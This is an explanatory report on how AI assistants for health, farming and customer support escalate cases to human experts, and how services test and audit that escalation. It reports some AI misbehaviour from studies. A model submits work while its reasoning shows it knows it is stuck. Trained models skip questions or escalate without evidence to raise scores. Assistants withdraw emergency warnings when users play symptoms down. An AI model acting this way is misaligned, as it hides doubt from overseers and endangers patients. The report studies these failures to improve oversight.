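An assistant can also ask for one missing fact instead of passing on the whole case. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026). They removed key information from programming and database tasks and let models ask for it. Another language model, which had a list of the missing facts, played the human who answered. Leading models of early 2026 completed 75 to 89% of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4 to 24% when they had to decide what to ask.

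Some models never detected that anything was missing, but Claude Opus 4.6 often did. In 45% of one class of its failures, it recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. This is also concealed doubt, and a service that can read the model's reasoning should escalate such cases.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B. It earned 0.3 points for each useful question, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and got a final score based on the share of missing facts it found. It learned to ask better questions and completed more tasks. Training on either database or programming tasks also improved its performance on the other, which suggests the model learned something general about when to ask.

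These scores would be a poor choice for a service with few experts. Even without the final score, asking raises the model's expected score whenever a question has more than a 25% chance of being useful, so the model could ask three useless questions for each useful one. A simulated human doesn't mind this, but the nurse-midwives who already ignored most of ASHABot's prompts would. The scores also reward every useful question, even if the assistant could have found the answer itself. A service should subtract points for the expert's time on every request, including the useful ones.

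Penalizing every question can cause the opposite problem, where the model asks too few. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a small medical model on simulated patients. Before choosing an action, it could ask about one finding at a time, losing 0.03 points per question. When it earned points only for the final action, it learned to ask less. In the diagnosis task, its average score rose from 0.25 to 0.29, but its questions fell from 2.5 per case to 1.8, while the best possible policy asks 3.9.

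In one simulated emergency, the best policy was to check four findings and then start emergency treatment, but the trained model most often asked one question and admitted the patient. This happened because each skipped question raises the score a little, while rare emergencies barely affect the average. Only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk, so the study can't show how common such failures are.

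Murphy and Saenz also tried giving credit for questions that reduce uncertainty about the patient's condition. With the credit, at least one of 12 attempts came close to the best possible score in 67% of 35 moderate-risk cases, compared with 38% without it. The right amount of credit varied by task. In a drug-dosing task, about three questions per case was ideal, but a low setting led to 1.2 and a high one to 4.1.

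They also warn about "unsupported escalation", where a model chooses emergency care without first gathering evidence that it's needed. This can raise the model's scores on emergencies while overwhelming a hospital with patients who don't need emergency care. Unless the user reports an explicit danger sign, a service should therefore score how the assistant reached its decision as well as the decision itself.

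Reinforcement learning can't strengthen an action that the model never takes. When Murphy and Saenz removed all high-risk examples from the initial fine-tuning, the model never chose emergency treatment. When they kept 30% of those examples, the model chose it again, but further training did not reliably fix the weakness. Real logs contain few emergencies, so a service should add many expert-written emergency cases to its training examples and keep its danger-sign rules outside the model.

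### Let a separate gate decide

A gate is a small program that decides whether the main model should answer. It scores each case, so the service can rank cases and change the threshold without retraining.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local or Escalate?*, built a gate that controls when a voice assistant escalates a question. The "expert" is a stronger model, GPT-5.5 with web search, rather than a person. Just before the assistant speaks, the gate uses the internal activity of the assistant's neural network to estimate the chance that the answer will be wrong. If the risk is high, the assistant says it needs a moment and consults GPT-5.5.

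The researchers fitted the gate to about 5,200 answers that another model had marked as right or wrong. The gate escalated half of 240 test questions at its most cautious setting.

| Policy | Right answers | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant answers everything | 42.1% | 1.1 seconds |
| Random half escalated | 60.8% | Not reported |
| Gate chooses half | 69.2% | 6.0 seconds |
| Everything escalated | 79.6% | 8.7 seconds |

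Accuracy rose by 27 points. Sending a random half of the questions to the stronger model would have raised it by about 19, so choosing which questions to send added about eight. That gain should matter more when reviews are scarce, but the study didn't test a human expert who takes hours to reply and sometimes never does.

The gate predicted specific false statements fairly well, but it predicted errors in multi-step reasoning no better than chance. Working out how much fungicide to put in a 16-litre sprayer takes several steps, so dose questions still need a fixed rule or a calculator. The number of escalations was also hard to control. A threshold set to escalate half of all questions escalated 21% of those in one outside collection and 62.5% in another. At 200 questions a day, that would be between 42 and 125 cases, so the threshold would also have to adjust to the queue.

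This kind of gate needs access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models rarely get. A service that uses a closed model can build a simpler gate from the type of question, the search results and the user's stage of pregnancy or crop. *TACIT-Switch* (2026) trains a gate that moves a task from a cheap model to a stronger one partway through. The operator sets the gate's threshold after training, and the cost of switching affects only that threshold. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* proves that the extra cost of such a system is bounded by how badly calibrated its estimates are. It recommends improving calibration before building a more sophisticated gate, because confident mistakes do the most damage.

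A system can use fixed rules, rather than the gate, to make the final decision about escalating. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer service system that uses learned signals to propose a handoff and fixed rules to decide whether to make it. The rules take account of previous requests for a person and previous attempts at clarification. Using fixed rules makes each decision easier to audit. On a crisis line, the rules should be able to add escalations to those the gate proposes, but not to block any that involve danger.

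### Reuse the experts' answers

Every expert reply could teach the assistant to handle the next similar case. The obvious method of training the model to imitate these replies is risky because experts often know things the assistant can't see. An agronomist who has visited the farm may state a dose because she read the label in the shed, but a model trained on her reply learns to state a dose without having seen any label.

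Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, measured this problem in customer support for a referral bonus programme. They split 2,760 replies from human operators into 8,680 factual claims and checked each against the records available to the AI. About a quarter of the claims lacked full support, and only 55% of replies had no unresolved claims or questions. The operators weren't necessarily wrong, because about half of the unresolved claims concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete in the AI's data.

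The team used the two kinds of claim differently. Unsupported claims showed editors and developers what to add to the documents and tools. Supported claims became points that the model should cover in its answer. The core of the score is

p × (0.3 + 0.7c)

where p is the share of the model's own claims that its evidence supports and c is the share of the operator's supported points that it covers. An accurate answer that covers none of those points still earns 0.3. An answer that covers all of them but invents half of its claims earns 0.5, and one that invents everything earns nothing. When the researchers scored coverage alone, judges found unsupported claims or broken rules in 77% of the model's written answers. With the final scores, which also penalise broken rules and missing the customer's need, the figure was 8.6%.

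The trained system can answer, ask for clarification or hand the case to an operator. In an eight-day randomised test, it closed 80.8% of conversations without an operator, compared with 63.3% for the company's older scripted bot, and operators spent 30% less time per customer. A closed conversation isn't always a solved problem, but fewer customers came back within 48 hours (28.9%, compared with 34.1%). Reviewers found critical errors in 0.7% of a sample. This is the strongest evidence here from real users and human staff, although the worst outcome was probably a lost bonus.

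For a small service, storing experts' answers in the assistant's documents is simpler than training a model on them. Staff can also delete a stored answer on the day a pesticide loses its approval, which they can't do with something a model learned in training. *Help Without Being Asked* (2026) describes a support system that extracts solutions from experts' conversations, then corrects or deletes entries that later conversations show to be wrong. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025), staff choose between two drafts while serving a customer and note any missing knowledge, so their normal work produces the training data.

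### What the laboratories ask of their models

A service that builds on a general model also inherits its developer's rules about professional help. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has final authority over how the company's model Claude should behave, though Anthropic acknowledges that training doesn't always achieve this. The document mostly relies on judgement instead of fixed rules. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's example of a rule that can backfire is "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". According to ChatAI's *Anthropic Updates Claude's Constitution With New Detail on Safety, Ethics, and Helpfulness*, Claude should still direct users to emergency services or give basic safety guidance when a life is at risk. This resembles the earlier recommendation to combine fixed categories with thresholds.

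Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes a small model, already in everyday use, that supplements Claude's judgement in crises by triggering a helpline banner. The small model also reacts to fictional scenarios about suicide, and the banner draws on a network of services in more than 170 countries. In its crisis protocol, Anthropic separately tells users that Claude is no substitute for professional mental health care.

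OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which OpenAI calls its formal framework for model behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by thezvi, lists the rules in the February 2025 version. Under one, the model should "provide information without giving regulated advice", and under another, it should support users in discussions of mental health. The rule on regulated advice is at "developer level", meaning a company building a service on the model can change it but the service's users cannot.

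OpenAI's usage policy also restricts advice that requires a licence, but it governs the people who use its products, not how its models are trained. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reports that rumours in late 2025 of a ban on such advice were false. OpenAI's head of medical AI said ChatGPT was never meant to replace experts but could still help people understand medical and legal questions.

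These rules are written for users everywhere, including many who can see a doctor this week. A service with few experts should replace any general advice to "consult a professional" with its own advice on what to do until an expert is available.

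## Test escalation before launch and check it in use

Staff quickly notice an escalation that wasted their time, but an emergency that the assistant answered as routine never reaches them. A service that waits for complaints will therefore hear mostly about unnecessary escalations, so it has to search for missed cases before launch and every week afterwards.

### Choose the measures

Suppose a service gets 10,000 questions a week, and 1% of them are emergencies. Its software flags 90% of the emergencies and mistakenly flags 5% of the other questions.

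| | Emergencies | Other questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

The basic measures all come from this table:

- **Emergency recall** is the share of emergencies that the software flags, here 90%.
- **The false-alarm rate** is the share of other questions that it flags, here 5%.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that are real emergencies. Here it is 90 out of 585, or about 15%.
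- **The under-triage rate** is the share of cases at one level of urgency that the software rates too low. **The over-triage rate** is the share that it rates too high.

With two levels, the under-triage rate is the 10% of emergencies that the software missed. If there are three or more, the service should report a separate rate for each, because sending a stroke patient to next week's clinic does far more harm than telling someone with a mild infection to stay at home.

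Precision is much higher on a test set full of emergencies, as with the Indian assistant MATRI. If half of the 10,000 questions were emergencies, the same software would have a precision of 95%. A supplier could report that figure even though the software will send nurses more than five false alarms for every real one.

None of these measures accounts for the experts' time, so a service also needs to know the expected loss when experts can review only a fixed number of cases. To calculate it, testers rank the cases as the live system would, give experts only as many as they can handle, and add up the losses from every wrong decision, including those on flagged cases that no expert reached. For example, testers might compare the software above with a less sensitive alternative when experts can review 200 flagged questions a week, in order of arrival.

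| | Original software | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Questions flagged | 585 | 300 |
| Emergencies among them | 90 | 75 |
| Emergencies an expert sees, with 200 slots | 31 | 50 |
| Emergencies an expert sees, with 600 slots | 90 | 75 |

If missing an emergency is as bad as losing 500 reviews, the original software loses the equivalent of about 34,600 reviews a week with 200 slots, and the alternative loses 25,000. The original software has higher recall, but it is the worse choice until the service hires more nurses or ranks its flags.

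### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it that month and published the results in Nature Medicine in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They used 60 short written cases, made up of 30 scenarios, each with and without data such as laboratory results. Each case had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race or sex, added an obstacle to getting care, or added a remark such as someone playing down the symptoms, giving 960 responses in total. The tool had to pick one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and could not ask questions first.

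It did worst at the two extremes. Among cases with a single right answer, it under-triaged 52% of emergencies and over-triaged 65% of the cases that belonged at home. The first figure made headlines, but it comes from only two illnesses:

| Emergency | Under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes | 5 of 32 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 128 |

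The researchers added the cases in the last row during peer review. Across all six illnesses, the tool under-triaged in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. In the peer review file published with Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper, one reviewer also objected to the total of 960. Most of the variations barely changed the tool's answers, so 16 versions of one asthma case are closer to one test than to 16 separate tests.

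The tool is supposed to show users at risk of suicide a prompt to contact a crisis line. Across seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, it did so in 41 of 224 responses. In one scenario, the user named a method, and the prompt appeared all 16 times. When the researchers added laboratory results to the same message, it never appeared. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the researchers' institution, quotes one of them calling the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The alerts appear to have been erratic rather than inverted, since the prompt appeared in 17% of responses when the user had named a method and in 20% when the user had not. A service can't rely on a prompt that may disappear when a message includes laboratory results.

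OpenAI told Pulse, a British magazine for doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the tool.

### What happened when others repeated it

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six leading models, but not ChatGPT Health itself, on the same 60 vignettes. They varied how each case was worded and how the model had to answer. Only four of the vignettes have "emergency department now" as their single right answer: the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, each with and without data.

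| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original rules | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

The full range, from 17% to 50%, includes a change in the wording of the patient's message. With the message held constant, changing only the answer format moved the rate from 21% to 50%. In every free-text miss, the model advised seeing a doctor soon, usually the same day, and the AI judges coded this as "within 24–48 hours". For ketoacidosis without data, models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. A doctor who checked two such answers considered them safe.

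The format can also have the opposite effect. In a smaller experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose emergency care in 25 multiple-choice attempts, but recommended it all 25 times when it answered in its own words.

The original study shows that a widely used product gave dangerous answers in some cases of asthma and ketoacidosis, and that its crisis prompts were unreliable. Two illnesses are too few to establish how often it misses emergencies in general. The replication shows that the measured rate depends heavily on the format. It doesn't show that the models are safe, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges scored it. ChatGPT Health got one of the four original vignettes wrong when they were presented without added remarks or obstacles, but four vignettes are too few to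 rank it against the other six models.

A handoff service can avoid much of this ambiguity by scoring the software's actions as well as its text. The log records whether a case entered the emergency queue, so nobody has to interpret "be seen today". The service should also label its test cases based on the care available in its own district. "See a doctor today" is reasonable advice near an open clinic, but if the clinic is closed until Thursday, the same patient may need to go to hospital.

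### How newer models do

In the replication, the six models sent every ketoacidosis case to the emergency department when they had to follow the original format. All eight misses were on the asthma case without data, which the doctor who checked the scoring did not consider a clear emergency.

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on cases in which the patient reveals facts in stages. The table shows results for five models given a short instruction to be safe, brief and clear about what to do. "Urgent" here means needing care the same day or sooner. The last column applies each false-alarm rate to the 9,900 non-emergencies in the earlier example.

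| Model | Urgent cases missed | False-alarm rate | False alarms a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 16.5% | 1,634 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.7% | 8.3% | 822 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.5% | 8.3% | 822 |
| Gemini Pro | 37.3% | 6.0% | 594 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model | 56.9% | 0.5% | 50 |

The models with fewer misses mostly raised more false alarms, so a buyer who sees only one of the two columns can easily pick the wrong model. The short instruction also had unpredictable effects. It reduced GPT-5.5's misses from 15.7% to 9.8% but raised Gemini Flash Lite's from 5.9% to 19.6% (from 3 to 10 of 51 urgent cases).

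The most common mistake was giving advice too early. When the right response was to ask for a missing fact, the models did so 34% of the time with the instruction and 19% without it. These figures are less reliable than they look, because GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and classified the answers, and the people who checked the cases were a doctoral student and a medical trainee. There are also newer versions of the models.

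A service should run its own tests before every upgrade, because a newer model isn't always better at catching emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies, always by recommending an assessment within 24–48 hours. It also compares older and newer versions from four companies. The newer version caught more emergencies for two companies, the same share for one and fewer for the other.

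### Why tests need real users

Most of these tests give the model a complete, well-written case, but real users leave things out. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues used a randomised trial at Oxford to measure how much this matters. In the 2024 trial, 1,298 people in the UK each imagined themselves in one of ten medical scenarios and decided what to do. Some could ask one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

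| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People who used a model chose the right level of care about as often as the control group but were worse at identifying the condition. Information got lost in both directions. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important facts, and in nine of those the user never supplied more. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but mostly alongside incorrect ones, and users were poor at picking the right one. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to go to hospital and the other to lie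 down in a dark room.

The third row shows that testing only with simulated patients can mislead. Language models playing the patient did much better than real people and behaved too consistently. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they got the level of care right every time or wrong every time. Their success at identifying conditions was unrelated to that of real users.

The trial used models that are now old, and the participants weren't ill. A later study suggests that a better interview fixes part of the problem. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 users of a fitness app described their real symptoms to one of five randomly assigned versions of an assistant. The four versions that interviewed the user before suggesting a diagnosis were about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. A fixed list of standard questions worked about as well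 as questions the model chose itself, so a small service that wants predictable software could use a fixed list. The study measured whether the right diagnosis was among the top five but not whether people went to the right place afterwards, which a handoff test also has to measure.

### A product that failed its own test

*Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, 2026) describes an unusually thorough test that the health company Verily ran on its AI assistant, using 772 invented cases. A language model played each patient and revealed facts only when the assistant asked for them. Five doctors assigned to each case judged its urgency without seeing the assistant's advice, and their most common answer counted as correct. Verily froze the software and set its limits before the test.

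| Doctors' verdict | Assistant: immediate care | Assistant: non-urgent care | Assistant: self-care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 378 | 27 | 1 |
| Non-urgent | 17 | 232 | 56 |
| Self-care | 0 | 23 | 36 |

The assistant under-triaged 6.9% of urgent cases (limit 5%) and 18.4% of non-urgent cases (limit 15%), so it failed on both. Its over-triage rate was 11.0%, well within the 30% limit. To pass, the whole margin of error had to be below the limit, so the assistant could have under-triaged only about 11 of the 406 urgent cases. This rule is worth copying because without it, an assistant could pass a small test by luck.

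The assistant missed only 3 of the 312 cases that all five doctors agreed were urgent. It missed 25 (27%) of the other 94, on which the doctors disagreed. In some of those 25, the assistant may have been right and most of the doctors too cautious. But ambiguous cases are also the ones that most need an expert, so a service should report them separately instead of leaving them out.

In this test, 96% of the recommendations to seek immediate care were correct, but more than half of the cases were urgent. If only 1% of cases were emergencies and the error rates stayed the same, the assistant would make 93 correct recommendations and about 460 false ones in 10,000 questions. Only about 17% of its recommendations to seek immediate care would then be correct.

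### Test in four stages

Each stage costs more than the last and puts more people at risk, so a service should fix the problems it finds before starting the next one.

**Testing should start with expert-labelled cases.** These should be real messages with names removed, in the languages and spellings that users write. At least three experts should label each one independently, and the cases on which they disagree should stay in the set. If the assistant catches 90% of 50 emergencies, its true recall could be from 78% to 97%. With 300 emergencies, the range narrows to about 86–93%. For a farming service, agronomists should label the last day on which an answer would still be useful, and any later answer should count as under-triage. If a case lacks a vital fact, the assistant should be able to ask for it and get a scripted answer, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend. Some cases should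 be hidden from the developers, who may otherwise tune the software to the test.

**The next step is to simulate whole conversations.** Simulated users are very good at finding faults, though poor at predicting how often real users will go wrong. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) simulated users of three real WhatsApp health services in India, Kenya and South Africa. The assistants often recognised an emergency and then withdrew the warning when the user played it down. One told a simulated user who was 32 weeks pregnant, and whose baby had been moving less, that a couple of small movements "can be normal". The Kenyan assistant at first kept to its advice in only two of nine such scenarios, but did so in all nine after several rounds of changes.

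Some of the failures came from the software around the model. In one conversation, the assistant escalated a new mother's high blood pressure, and the system closed the session when she sent a polite reply. In another, the assistant sent a case for clinical review and returned the user to the main menu. Her next message, about voices telling her to harm her baby, went to the menu instead of to a person. No change to the model's instructions could have fixed these failures. Testers should therefore read the conversation and also check each handoff in the log and the experts' queue.

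Simulations can have their own faults. The Kenyan assistant once addressed a farmer as a new mother because its memory carried over from the previous simulated user. The South African assistant stopped saying that a child with signs of meningitis could wait until morning but still never sent the family to hospital, so a test that checked only for false reassurance would have passed it.

This stage should end with a test in which a few dozen people from the intended community act out cases on their own phones, then say what they would do next. The Oxford trial suggests that many will not follow the assistant's advice.

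**Before launch, the assistant should run silently beside staff.** It sorts live messages, but staff handle every case and do not see its decisions. Another expert then reviews the cases where staff and the assistant disagree, plus a random sample of those where they agree, since both may have missed the same emergency. If 1% of questions are emergencies, a service that receives 10,000 questions a week collects 300 emergencies in three weeks, while one that receives 200 a day needs five months. The silent run also shows how many cases the assistant would have escalated on the busiest day, which matters more for staffing than the average. For a farming service, the run should include the weeks when pests are at their worst.

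**Expert capacity should limit the number of users at launch.** If the software flags about 6% of questions and the nurses can take 60 cases a week, the service can accept roughly 1,000 questions a week. The Boston trial of the diagnostic AI AMIE is a good model for the first hundred users. Doctors watched every chat, with fixed rules for stopping it, and spoke to each patient straight afterwards to correct any errors. Brodeur and colleagues checked the medical records eight weeks later. A service short of doctors could begin with the same live supervision, then have a nurse read every conversation the same day, and only later check a sample. Choosing at random which villages or clinics go first also provides a comparison group at almost no cost.

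### Audit the cases nobody escalated

After launch, the most important check is to review a random sample of the questions the assistant settled alone. It is also the easiest check to do badly, because a small sample can miss rare emergencies. In the weekly example, the 9,415 unflagged questions include ten emergencies. Reviewers who read 100 of those questions at random have about a 10% chance of finding any emergencies. To have a 95% chance, they would have to read more than 2,400.

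A better design is to sample more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose 1,000 of the unflagged questions mention a symptom, and they include eight of the ten missed emergencies. A reviewer who reads 300 of these at random will find 2.4 missed emergencies on average, compared with 0.3 in 300 chosen at random from all unflagged questions. The service then counts each missed emergency in the first sample as about 3.3 when it estimates the total. It still needs a smaller random sample of the remaining questions, because the software that divides them may miss signs of an emergency.

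The service should draw some of its audit sample from people who wrote again within two days, and some from each language. It should mix audited cases with escalated ones, without labels, because reviewers may otherwise assume the audited cases are safe. Reviewers should audit questions about symptoms the same day, so a nurse can still phone someone whose emergency the assistant missed.

### Track what happened to people

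**Time to a human answer.** The service should report the share of all escalated cases that got a human answer before their deadline, and count the rest as failures. An average over answered cases leaves out everyone who is still waiting. ASHABot's average of 58.6 hours, for example, covered only the few questions that got an agreed answer. Urgent cases need a separate figure, because a few slow replies about bleeding would barely show among thousands of quick ones about vitamins.

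To find out whether people got care after a referral, the service should phone a random sample of those it referred. Suppose it tries 100, reaches 70, and 56 of them say they got care. That is 80% of those reached, but the figure for all 100 could be from 56% to 86%, depending on the 30 who didn't answer, and they may well be worse off. Callers should also ask anyone who didn't go why not, because referrals to a clinic that charges too much will keep failing however accurate the triage is.

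To measure outcomes, a health service can ask what the clinic found and whether the user is better. A farming service can ask after two weeks whether the treatment worked, and at harvest what the field produced. These results are slow to arrive and depend on much besides the advice, but without them a service could have excellent triage figures and not know whether it was helping anyone.

User satisfaction is a poor measure of whether escalation works. Mittal and colleagues point out that someone who has just played down a symptom will welcome a reply that agrees, so the most dangerous answers can get good ratings.

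The system also needs regular tests while it runs. Staff can send an invented emergency through the whole system every hour to check that it reaches the right queue, and hold an occasional unannounced drill to see whether a person accepts it. They should also rerun the labelled cases before every change to the model, the instructions or the documents. OpenAI told Pulse that it updates ChatGPT Health continuously, so a service that depends on such a product should rerun a small set of cases every day.

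### Decide in advance what stops the service

A team that has spent a year building an assistant will find reasons to keep it running. Before launch, the team should therefore write down which signs require stopping the assistant and what must happen next.

| Sign | Immediate action |
|---|---|
| The assistant treats a listed danger sign as routine | Stop automatic answers on that topic |
| An unsupported pesticide dose reaches a farmer | Stop all dose advice and contact everyone who received it |
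| A test emergency does not reach a person | Stop all automatic answers until the route works |
| Urgent cases pass their deadline with nobody accepting them | Admit no new users and move staff from routine questions |
| The audit finds more missed emergencies than the preset limit | Send that category to experts, or stop answering it |
| The supplier changes the model without warning | Return to the tested version, or stop until the tests pass |
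| Someone suffers serious harm after following the advice | Suspend that type of advice during the investigation |

The audit limit has to allow for chance. An audit that finds an average of 2.4 missed emergencies a week will find none in some weeks and five in others. It will find seven or more in only about 1% of weeks, so seven is a sensible weekly limit. Detecting a slower decline requires a second limit, such as one on the total over two months. Listed danger signs don't need this allowance, because fixed rules should catch them every time and a single miss means something is broken.

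A sudden fall in escalations also needs investigating the same day, because a broken link to the experts' queue would produce the same figures as a real improvement.

Users should still get a reply when the assistant is stopped. It can switch to a fixed message that gives the emergency number, the danger signs and the hours of a staffed line, and a person should contact everyone whose case is still open. Any nurse, counsellor or agronomist on duty should be able to stop the assistant without asking a manager. Before it restarts, someone outside the product team should confirm that it now handles the failed case correctly and still passes the full set of labelled cases, since fixing one rule can easily break another.
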